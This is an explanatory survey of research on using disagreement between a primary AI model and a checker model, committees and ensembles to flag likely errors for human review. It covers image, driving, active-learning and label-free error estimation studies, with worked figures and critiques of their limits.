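# Disagreement between stronger and weaker AI models as a signal for human review

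## The proposal and an early test of it

Disagreement between AI models can help decide which of a model's outputs a person should read. A primary model produces the outputs that somebody intends to use. A second model, the checker, runs on the same input or reads the primary model's answer. The checker can be stronger than the primary model, about as strong, or weaker. Software measures how far the two models' outputs differ and sends the case to a person if the difference passes a threshold. The remaining outputs are used without review. Researchers have tried this method on photographs, steering commands and exam questions. Its value depends on how often the primary model is wrong when the two models disagree.

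### Why people need a signal

Wrong answers are easy to spot during development because test questions come with an answer key, but there is no key once a model is in use. A clinic that already had the correct reading of every scan, for example, would have no reason to run a model. Someone can usually produce the correct answer by doing the task by hand, but that takes the labour the model was meant to save, so people check only the share of outputs they have time for, which is called the review budget.

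Software teams are running into this limit now. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) attributes this to relative speed: a senior engineer used to read code faster than a junior one could write it, and coding agents have reversed that. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company and interviewed 24. AI-assisted writing had added to reviewers' burden, and people who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up with the volume. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored that survey, so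 the exact percentages may be unreliable.

The obvious first check is the primary model's own confidence in its answer. A classifier uses the softmax function to turn its raw scores into a probability for each possible answer, and a language model does the same for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested the simplest rule, which is to distrust answers with a low top probability. The rule worked fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a right answer had a higher top probability than a wrong one 93% of the time. But the wrong answers still had an average top probability of 80%, and a network trained to read handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

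This rule misses confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives high probability or repeats on every attempt. Changing the threshold doesn't help much, because these errors have confidence scores similar to those of right answers, and a threshold strict enough to flag them will also flag a great many right answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026) argue more generally in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that a model's own probabilities can show how confident it is, but not whether the confidence is warranted.

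Confident errors are fairly common. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on trivia questions that each model reliably answered correctly under a direct prompt. Rewording the prompt sometimes produced a wrong answer, and the models gave between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers with high certainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which would mean that the field has been selecting for confident errors.

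The main reason to use a second model as a checker is that, because it was trained differently, it may assign a low probability to the first model's wrong answer.

### Five outcomes and four measures

Gorbett and Jana illustrate their method with the question of which year the United States entered the Second World War. Their primary model confidently answered 1942, but the right answer is 1941. With a checker added, a question like this has five possible outcomes. The years below are examples, and the letters stand for the share of all inputs in each row.

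| Outcome | Primary model | Checker | Flag? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (R) | 1941 | 1941 | No | A right answer goes through |
| Only the primary wrong (P) | 1942 | 1941 | Yes | The reviewer sees an error |
| Only the checker wrong (C) | 1941 | 1942 | Yes | The reviewer spends time on a right answer |
| Both wrong, different answers (D) | 1942 | 1940 | Yes | The reviewer sees an error |
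| Both wrong, same answer (S) | 1942 | 1942 | No | An error goes through |

A checker doesn't have to be right to be useful. If it answers 1940 it is no help with the history, but it still sends the wrong answer to a person. The case that defeats the method is the shared error, where both models give the same wrong answer and there is no difference to flag. (A signal that compares probabilities instead of answers may still register something there, since two models can give one answer with very different confidence.)

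Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, or (P + D) / (P + C + D). Recall is the share of the primary model's wrong outputs that are flagged, or (P + D) / (P + D + S). The share of inputs flagged, P + C + D, must not exceed the review budget. If reviewers correct every flagged error, the remaining error rate is S.

These formulas suit a yes-or-no flag. Many signals are scores, which are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher on the signal than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The 93% on CIFAR-10 above is an AUROC of 0.93. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Gorbett and Jana used the spread of the primary model's own probabilities as the signal and got an average AUROC of only 0.595.

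AUROC does not account for how rare errors are, which matters for review queues. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit reader had an AUROC of 0.97, but because it erred on just 1.7% of digits, precision averaged over all thresholds was roughly 48%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes and an error rate of 20.7%, the AUROC was lower, at 0.87, but average precision was higher, at about 62%. A reviewer would therefore see more false alarms with the digit reader, despite its higher AUROC.

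### Hard, unfamiliar, wrong

People who propose disagreement as a signal tend to conflate three claims about a flagged case. The first is that the input is hard, meaning that capable models and people often get it wrong. The second is that the input is unlike the training data (out-of-distribution). The third, which is the one a reviewer cares about, is that this output is wrong.

An input can be hard, unfamiliar or wrongly answered without being either of the other two. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is hard, but it is not unfamiliar if it comes from the same collection as the training digits, and a classifier may still read it correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an unfamiliar input that causes no trouble. The researchers brightened test photographs step by step until their image network's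 accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%, but the network labelled one photograph of a cat correctly at every step. The trivia questions of Simhi and colleagues show that a model can also be wrong when the input is neither hard nor unfamiliar. The model repeatedly answers such a question correctly, but gets it wrong after an ordinary rewording.

Guérin and colleagues also measured how well detecting unfamiliar images works as a way to catch a classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and calculated its recall, the share of the classifier's errors it would find, for 27 collections of unfamiliar images and two network designs. Some collections showed only objects from classes the classifier had never learned, so every answer on them had to be wrong. Even there, the median recall was below 93%, because the classifier also erred on familiar images. Recall was worse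 for blurred or brightened images and for images altered by an attacker, and precision dropped as well, since the classifier got many of those right. Their network even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and errors to runway detection for landing aircraft, with separate categories of monitor for inputs unlike the training data and for inputs on which the model fails.

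To show that disagreement finds errors, someone has to count the errors, because a high rate of disagreement on strange or difficult inputs is not enough evidence.

### Arguing Machines on photographs

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Jenik and Reimer, 2017) was an early attempt at this at MIT. The first version dealt only with driving. A later experiment on photographs appears in the workshop paper, Fridman's *Arguing Machines* (2019). It is easier to interpret than the driving experiment because the correct answer for each photograph is known.

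The primary model was ResNet-50 and the checker was VGG-16, two standard image networks of the time. Both had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The researchers ran both models on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and flagged an image whenever the two top predictions differed. This flagged 11,645 images, or 23.3%. They assumed that a person reviews every flagged image and always labels it correctly.

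ResNet-50 alone had a top-1 error of 25.2%, meaning that its first choice was wrong that often. With review of the flagged images the error fell to 10.7%. Sending the same number of images to people at random would have brought it to 19.3%. Precision was 62.4% and recall 57.6%. Together with VGG-16's own error rate of 29.0%, these figures are enough to work out how many images fell into each of the five outcomes, to within rounding:

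| Outcome | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33,020 | 66.0% |
| Only ResNet-50 wrong | 2,480 | 5.0% |
| Only VGG-16 wrong | 4,380 | 8.8% |
| Both wrong, different labels | 4,790 | 9.6% |
| Both wrong, same label | 5,330 | 10.7% |

The remaining 10.7%, in the bottom row, consists entirely of shared errors, assuming a perfect reviewer. A more careful reviewer or a bigger review budget can't reduce that number under this flagging rule, because the two networks gave these images the same label, so the rule doesn't flag them.

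The two networks had similar designs and the same training data, and they often failed on the same images. Both were wrong on 20.2% of images, compared with about 7.3% if their errors had been independent. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label more than half the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels, presumably in part because they had learned from the same images. The paper instead calls it surprising that, despite their similarities, the networks "do not fail the same way".

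Disagreement was still a useful signal, because reviewers found an error in five out of eight flagged images, compared with one in four under random review. VGG-16 was also wrong on about two thirds of the flagged errors, so most of the benefit came from cases where the checker didn't have the right answer. The yes-or-no flag has an AUROC of about 0.73, counting ties as half. A perfect signal with the same review budget would have done much better, leaving an error rate of 1.9%. The two networks were also close in accuracy, and a much weaker checker would have raised more false alarms.

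The researchers also scored the same flags by top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the model's first five choices. Review cut that error from 8.0% to 2.8%, compared with 6.2% for random review. Recall rose to 64.6%, but precision fell to 22.2%. Precision fell because two networks can rank different labels first and still both have the true one in their top five, so most of the flagged answers now counted as right. Open-ended tasks have the same problem, since two different answers can both be acceptable.

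The design makes the result look better in two ways. First, it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, but real reviewers do, and flagged images are likely to include more than their share of confusing ones. If a reviewer got one flagged image in ten wrong, the remaining error would be about 13.0% instead of 10.7%. Second, the experiment compares disagreement with random review but not with ResNet-50's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had already shown to be a decent signal. The researchers assumed that the primary model gives out only its final answer, which is reasonable for a proprietary system. Where the model's probabilities are available, the experiment can't show that the second network added anything to them.

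### Arguing Machines on the road

In the driving test, the primary system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. The checker was a neural network that predicted a steering angle from video of the road ahead. It was trained to match Autopilot's steering, using 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas.

The software measured disagreement by limiting both steering angles to 10 degrees either way, rescaling them to run from −1 to 1, and adding up the differences between them over one second (30 video frames). It raised a flag when the sum passed a threshold. The best threshold was 10, equivalent to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees over the second. The researchers installed the system in a Model S, with a warning on a screen, and reported that it seemed to work reliably during an evening rush hour.

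There is no set of correct answers for steering, so Fridman and colleagues used the 6,500 disengagements in their data as a stand-in. A disengagement occurred when the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. They counted the five seconds before each one and the second after it as a disengagement period, then tested whether they could use disagreement to distinguish those periods from the rest of the driving. Their main result was 90.4% accuracy.

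That figure depends on how they chose the test windows, half of which came from disengagement periods and half from other driving. At the best threshold, the rate of flagging ordinary windows and the rate of missing disengagement windows averaged 9.6%. The paper then claims 90.4% accuracy for any one-second period of Autopilot driving. This doesn't follow, because disengagements are much rarer in real driving. Six seconds for each of 6,500 disengagements makes 39,000 seconds out of 1,512,000 (420 hours), or about 2.6% of the time, so a system that never raised a flag would be 97.4% accurate.

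Precision falls the most. If both failure rates are 9.6%, then over the 420 hours the system would correctly flag about 35,000 seconds of disengagement periods, or just under 10 hours. It would also flag 9.6% of the other 1,473,000 seconds, producing about 39 hours of false alarms. Precision would then be about 20%, compared with 90% on the evenly sampled windows. A different split between the two rates changes the result somewhat (with false alarms at 5% and misses at 14.2%, precision is about 31%), but no plausible split brings it near the headline figure.

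The 20% figure includes disengagements that didn't follow an Autopilot error, since drivers also take back the wheel for reasons such as leaving the motorway. A later MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, examined 18,928 disengagements and found "tricky situations" in 8,729 of them, so more than half involved nothing especially challenging. If the same proportion held in the earlier data, and tricky cases were no more likely to be flagged than other disengagements, only about one flagged second in eleven would have belonged to a situation where Autopilot needed help.

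## Committees of models in active learning

Arguing Machines used disagreement to decide which outputs a person should check. Researchers had been using disagreement since the early 1990s to decide which examples people should label for training. Unlabelled data is often easy to collect but slow to label. For example, anyone can record hours of speech, but somebody then has to transcribe it. Active learning is the practice of choosing which examples to label, in the hope that a few well-chosen ones will train a model as well as many random ones. Usually, software scores every example in an unlabelled pool, people label the highest scorers, the model trains again on the enlarged set, and the process repeats. This is only worthwhile if it works better than labelling the same number of examples at random.

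*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed using disagreement among a committee of models to choose which inputs to label. The models are all trained on the same labelled data, and the next input to label is one that half of them classify as positive and half as negative.

### Why a split is informative

Suppose the true rule is one of a fixed set of candidate rules. The version space is the set of candidates that fit every label collected so far. Each new label removes the candidates that predicted the opposite. If 95% of the version space predicts "positive" for some input, the label will probably be positive and remove only the other 5%. If the version space splits evenly, either label removes half of it.

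If a share F of the version space predicts "positive", the expected information gain from the label is −F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂(1 − F) bits. This is 1 bit for an even split and 0.29 bits for a split of 95 to 5.

For most models, nobody can calculate F because the version space is too complicated to measure. A committee avoids this calculation by sampling candidates from the version space. Two candidates drawn at random disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), which also peaks at an even split, so the inputs they disagree on tend to divide the whole version space more evenly.

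### A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7

In the simplest case, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule is a single threshold, with inputs below it negative and all others positive. If 0.3 is labeled negative and 0.7 positive, any threshold between them fits, so the version space is that interval. For an input x inside it, the share of possible thresholds that make x positive is u = (x − 0.3)/0.4, and two random thresholds from the interval give x different labels with probability 2u(1 − u).

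| Input x | u | Chance that two thresholds split | Expected gain from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.54 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.81 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

A random input falls outside the interval 60% of the time, and its label then adds no information. This happens more often as the interval shrinks. With no earlier labels to start from, ten random labels leave an average error of about 5.6% for a threshold chosen at random from those consistent with the labels. Ten labels, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, would leave 0.03%. The inputs selected by a committee of two aren't always at the midpoint, but each label cuts the interval to 60% of its length on average, so ten of them leave an error of about 0.2%.

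Using a committee reduces only the number of labels needed. As the committee improves, its members disagree on fewer inputs, so finding the next useful one takes longer. Seung and colleagues found that the search time is inversely proportional to the remaining error.

### The 1997 theorem

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) turned this into a guarantee in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. Their algorithm draws a random input and two random members of the version space. It discards the input if the two agree on its label and requests the label if they differ. It stops after a long enough run of agreements.

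The theorem makes strong assumptions. The labels must contain no noise. The true rule must belong to the class of candidates and come from a known probability distribution over them (the researchers later relax "known" to "known within a constant factor"). The committee members must be random draws from the version space. The class must have a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination (1 for thresholds). Each query must also yield more than a fixed amount of information g on average, whatever the earlier answers were.

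Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final error is below ε and the algorithm uses fewer than (10(d + 1)/g) ln(4m/δ) labels. Here m, the maximum number of unlabelled inputs the algorithm screens, is the larger of 4d/(eδ) and (160(d + 1)/(gε)) × L², where L is the larger of 6 and ln(80(d + 1)/(εδ²g)).

The number of labels needed grows slowly as the target error shrinks. For thresholds, g is about 0.84 bits. With 95% certainty, reaching an error of 1% takes at most about 490 labels and 9.6 million unlabelled inputs. Reaching 0.1% takes at most about 550 labels and 125 million inputs, so the limit on labels rises by only about an eighth when the target error falls tenfold. These limits are very pessimistic, since seven labels are enough to bring the average error in the threshold game below 1%.

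The proof uses the total information in the labels to limit the number of queries. For m random inputs, this information grows only with the logarithm of m, because a trained learner can already predict most new labels. Each query yields at least g bits, so the number of queries can't grow faster than the logarithm of m. The gaps between queries must therefore get longer, and eventually the algorithm stops.

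The requirement about g doesn't always hold. Freund and colleagues proved that it holds for perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, when the inputs and the possible rules are distributed close to uniformly. They also showed that gaining information isn't enough to reduce errors. In a problem with two separate thresholds, one for each of two types of input, the version space is a rectangle. A learner that asks only about the first type can gain a full bit from every label while its errors on the second type never fall. Query by committee avoids this because it picks from random inputs, which keep including both types.

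One step in the argument directly supports using disagreement as an error signal for review. Given only the learner's data, the true rule is another random draw from the version space. The chance that a randomly drawn member is wrong about an input therefore equals the chance that two such members disagree about it.

Disagreement is still a mediocre flag for human review. If two thresholds are drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7, with one as the primary model and the other as the checker, the primary model is wrong on 13.3% of all inputs and the pair disagrees on 13.3%. With only two possible labels, exactly one of the pair is wrong whenever they differ, and by symmetry it is the primary model half the time, so precision is 50%. Because the disagreement and error rates are equal, recall is also 50%. The other half of the primary model's errors go unflagged because the checker makes them too.

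### When the assumptions fail

Now suppose that inputs are positive only between 0.5 and 0.9, so the true rule isn't a threshold. The labels at 0.3 and 0.7 fit this rule too. Every threshold in the version space classifies 0.95 as positive, so the committee never splits on it and never queries its label. The queries close in on 0.5, while the 10% of inputs above 0.9 stay misclassified because the committee is unanimous on all of them. Labelling ten random inputs would probably expose the problem, since there is a 65% chance that at least one is above 0.9. No threshold fits a negative label there, so that label would also show that the whole class of rules was wrong.

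A single wrong label can cause a similar failure. If the true threshold is 0.45 and an annotator mistakenly marks 0.5 as negative, the version space becomes 0.5 to 0.7, which excludes the true rule. Every remaining member wrongly labels inputs between 0.45 and 0.5 as negative, so no two members will ever disagree on them. Freund and colleagues left noisy labels and rules outside the class as open problems.

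### Measuring disagreement in practice

Nobody knows how to draw a modern neural network at random from its version space, so researchers build committees in other ways. For example, they train each member on a different random resample of the labelled data, or run one network several times with different random parts switched off each time (dropout). They also need a measure of disagreement that works for more than two members and more than two labels.

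Vote entropy depends only on each member's top answer. If a share p(y) of the committee votes for label y, vote entropy is the sum of −p(y) log p(y) over the labels. Some researchers divide it by its maximum so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. With six members, a five-to-one vote then scores 0.25, a three-to-three vote scores 0.39, and six different answers score 1.

Average divergence from the committee mean uses the members' full probabilities. Averaging them gives a consensus probability for each label. For each member, the calculation takes the sum over labels of P(y) log(P(y)/consensus(y)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and then averages the result over the members. The two measures can rank cases quite differently, as three committees of two members show:

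| Each member's probability of "positive" | Vote entropy | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 bits |

The near-tie in the second row has high vote entropy, as a serious split would, but its average divergence is close to zero because both members are unsure in the same way. The next section discusses the difference between shared doubt and real conflict.

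### Two failures

Committees don't reliably choose better training examples than random selection does. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested three kinds of text classifier on four datasets. They selected examples using committees of ten models trained on resampled data, and using two other active learning methods. Across all the methods, active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of comparisons. For query by committee alone, their results work out to 12 wins in 24. It won all six comparisons on judging whether a sentence was subjective, but only one of six on sorting questions by topic. In the worst case, on the question-sorting task, a convolutional network trained on the committee's choices reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for the same number of random examples.

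The selected examples were also suited to the particular model used to select them. When Lowell and colleagues used one kind of model to select the data and another to learn from it, active learning beat random selection only 37.5% of the time, and committees did so 15 times in 48. This is a serious drawback because labelled data tends to outlast models. For picking out names in text, the gains were consistent and did carry over to other models. Someone starting a new project can't tell in advance which result to expect without labelling a large random sample, which active learning was supposed to avoid.

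The other failure is in which examples the methods pick. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. The one based on disagreement, BALD, measures how much a network's answers vary under dropout. None of the eight consistently beat random selection, and some did worse. The result held even on two small datasets with only 20 possible answers.

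To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and recorded how much probability it gave to the correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples in the main dataset, VQA-2, that probability started low and stayed low. The researchers read 100 of these hard examples from VQA-2 and 100 from a second dataset. All of them fell into a few recognisable groups, such as questions that required reading text in the image, questions that needed outside knowledge, and vague questions like "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Active learning picked many of these examples early because the models stayed uncertain about them however many labels they got.

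When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool that contained most of these examples, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. These results are good evidence about the cause, but they don't provide a remedy, because identifying the bad examples required a model trained on all the labels. Active learning also had little room to help on VQA-2, where a model trained on half the pool gained only 2 percentage points of accuracy from the other half.

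### Committees of language models

Committees today can consist of finished language models from different companies. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six such models label 6,595 remarks by maths tutors, choosing from 30 labels defined in a codebook. They mixed companies because, in a preliminary test, asking one model to imitate different experts changed its labels less than switching to another company's model did.

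The researchers then picked 120 remarks, favouring those for which the models proposed many competing labels and using vote entropy to break ties. Two experts each spent just under three hours labelling the remarks and explaining their choices, and a language model rewrote the codebook based on their answers. On 4,032 other remarks, the six models' combined accuracy was 53.4% with the original codebook, 57.8% with a version the same experts had revised by hand over six months, and 64.9% with the language model's version.

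That is a large improvement for six hours of work, but it is hard to say how much of it came from using disagreement to choose the remarks. He and colleagues had no comparison group in which the experts explained randomly chosen remarks. The experts had also just spent those six months on the same task, so they were unusually well prepared to explain the remarks. The disagreement cases did not improve accuracy without expert input. When a language model used them to revise the codebook on its own, accuracy was 53.1%, slightly below where it started.

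*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selected examples with random ones in preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Choosing prompts by uncertainty and then filtering the pairs gave little or no benefit over random selection. The method doesn't use a committee, so this is only indirect evidence about committees. The suggested explanation is that pretraining already gives modern models so much knowledge that clever selection can add little, which would apply to committees too.

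Disagreement works much better for choosing between models. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the best of many candidate models for a task while labelling as few questions as possible. It compares this method with five simpler ones, including random selection, on 23 datasets. Picking the questions with the least agreement was the strongest of the five on 17 datasets, and random selection was the strongest on none. The paper's own method also uses disagreement, but gives more weight to models that still have a good chance of being the best. It needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. Disagreement suits this task because a question that every candidate answers identically can't help distinguish them.

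### Worth labelling, or likely to be wrong

In active learning, a label is valuable for what it teaches the model about other inputs. In review, the point is to correct one output. The image questions show how far apart these can be. A question that requires reading text is a poor purchase for a model that can't learn to read, but the model's answer to it is probably wrong, so a reviewer should see it. A method can fail at active learning precisely because it keeps finding errors. (The vague questions are no use to anyone, since several answers to them are acceptable.)

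Missed examples also matter more in review than in active learning. An active learner needs a supply of informative examples, but it doesn't need high recall and can miss thousands of others without harm. In review, every wrong output that the signal fails to flag goes into use.

So a committee that picks good training examples may still be a poor guide to errors, and whether its disagreement predicts errors needs a separate test. He and colleagues ran a small one on 825 remarks that the experts had already labelled. The accuracy of a majority vote of three models generally fell as disagreement among the three rose. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from chemistry, for models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The spread of a committee's predictions correlated only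 weakly with their actual error, across different pools of data, rounds of training and ways of building the committee. Selecting training examples by disagreement about energy could still reduce the final energy error.

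## Ensemble uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

A committee of neural networks is usually a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the standard method, which is to train the same network several times (the paper recommends five) with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, then average the members' probabilities. Every member trains on the full data set, whereas some committees in active learning give each member its own random resample. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in the paper's experiments this loss of data made the ensemble worse.

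Averaging the networks' predictions cut the error rate on ImageNet from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained an ensemble to read handwritten digits and then showed it letters of the alphabet, so every answer had to be wrong. As they added members, the averaged probabilities on the letters spread more evenly across the digits. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

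Results like this one support the common claim that disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar inputs. But a flat average prediction doesn't show that the ensemble's members disagree, because each member's prediction could be equally flat.

### Doubt and disagreement

The entropy formula used for a committee's votes also works on probabilities, where it measures how spread out they are. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction, which splits exactly into two parts:

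entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The mutual information is the disagreement term. It measures how much the prediction depends on which member made it, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities. It equals the average divergence from the committee mean, one of the two measures used in active learning. Three ensembles of two members show how the parts behave when there are two possible labels:

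| The members' probabilities | Total | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One 99/1, the other 1/99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Both 99/1, and both wrong | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives the usual interpretation. The average entropy of the members' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, as with a blurred photograph. Disagreement among the members represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce.

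That interpretation can fail, because disagreement reveals ignorance only when that ignorance leads the members to different predictions. If an ensemble trained to read digits is given a letter and every member spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, disagreement is zero, even though the members are uncertain only because they never learned letters.

Disagreement alone misses some answers that need review. When both models in the ensemble say 50/50, the answer is about as likely to be wrong as right, but a flag based on disagreement would miss it. A flag based on total uncertainty would catch it, but would also send people some questions that nobody can settle. Neither measure catches the error when both models confidently give the same wrong answer.

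### Estimating an error rate without labels

Suppose two networks each get 10% of images wrong. They never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes, and they disagree on 20% of images if they have no mistakes in common. In practice, the disagreement rate is often close to the 10% error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal observed this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the two rates nearly match even when both networks train on the same data.

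In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of image networks on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. When the two networks in a pair had different training images and different starting weights, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%. When only the order of the images differed, they were 33.5% and 30.2%. So someone with unlabelled images could estimate a network's error rate fairly well by training a second copy and counting how often the two disagree.

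Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if its vote shares match how often each label is correct. If 80% of the members vote "cat" on an image and 20% vote "dog", two randomly chosen members disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the images with this split show cats, and a random member gets those wrong 20% of the time. The other 20% show dogs, and a random member gets those wrong 80% of the time. The average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same calculation works for any split of the votes, so a calibrated ensemble's expected disagreement equals its expected error.

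This is close to the argument behind query by committee, where the true rule is another random draw from the version space. Calibration means that the correct label behaves, on average, like one more member's vote.

The example also shows why a good estimate of the error rate may not help find the errors. Every image in the group has the same 32% chance of disagreement, but members are four times as likely to be wrong on the dogs as on the cats, and there is no way to tell the two apart from the votes. Jiang and colleagues note that in practice the equality fails for individual images. Disagreement is higher than error on some images and lower on others, and the differences happen to cancel out.

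The equality also doesn't determine how good the flags are. Suppose two networks each err on 33.6% of images and disagree on 34.8%. If one or the other is right whenever they disagree, precision is 50% and recall is 52%. If they never give the same wrong answer, precision is 97% and recall is 100%. Both cases are consistent with these rates, so labels are needed to tell which one applies.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labelling some of that data, and those labels could be used to count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

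An ensemble calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated elsewhere. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the ordinary test images and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but includes pictures from ImageNet. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on the ordinary test images, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration therefore weakens where people most need the estimate.

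The estimate held up better than its explanation. In the same experiment, the error rate rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. Jiang and colleagues had also found that the equality roughly held across many changes of style in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, it failed when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and when they were trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Those are big changes, but a user could not have told from the disagreement rate alone that the estimate had failed.

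### When the data changes

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe a method that comes with a partial warning of this kind. They compared hundreds of networks of many designs on familiar data and on changed versions of it. Earlier work had shown that networks' accuracies on the two often fall along a straight line when plotted on a probit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%. They found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of networks does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the agreement line can be used in place of the accuracy line.

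For example, CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs gathered in the same way as CIFAR-10. Its agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on familiar images has a probit value of 1.645, so its predicted probit value on the new photographs is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, or an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%. Across the datasets where the pattern held, the method's estimates of the error rate were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

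The pattern failed on Camelyon17, a set of images of cancer tissue, where a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy. It was also weak on wildlife photographs from camera traps. In both cases the agreement points scattered too, so a user could have seen without any labels that the estimate was unreliable, which is an advantage over the simple equality. The matching slopes seem to be peculiar to neural networks, since Baek and colleagues didn't find them for other kinds of model such as random forests. Nobody has fully explained why they occur.

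Other researchers train models specifically to disagree. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a method called Detectron, which starts with a deployed classifier and a small batch of new, unlabelled cases. It trains a second classifier of the same type to get the original training examples right while contradicting the deployed classifier on as many of the new cases as it can. The disagreement goal has so little weight that contradicting the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.

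When the new cases resemble the training data, the second classifier can rarely disagree with the first without also making mistakes on the training examples. It can disagree freely on unfamiliar cases, because the training data barely limits its answers there. Further classifiers are then trained to disagree with the first on the remaining cases, and the score is the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagrees with the first.

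Ginsberg and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the data hasn't changed, a new batch and a familiar batch are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to show more disagreement. Two batches of ten tie at least 18% of the time, so the new batch should show more disagreement at most 41% of the time. A higher probability than that means the data has changed. But the theorem only covers cases that the second classifier hasn't trained on, and holding some back from a batch of ten would leave too few. Detectron therefore trains the classifier and measures disagreement on the same cases, then repeats the procedure on familiar cases for comparison.

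*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, D3M, that avoids the retraining. The last layer of the network is a probability distribution from which software can draw many slightly different versions of the classifier. For each batch of data, the software records the disagreement rate of the version that differs most from the average prediction. It first scores many batches of familiar data this way, then raises an alert when a new batch scores higher than nearly all of them. The training data is no longer needed once the familiar batches have been scored, which matters for hospitals that can't share patient records.

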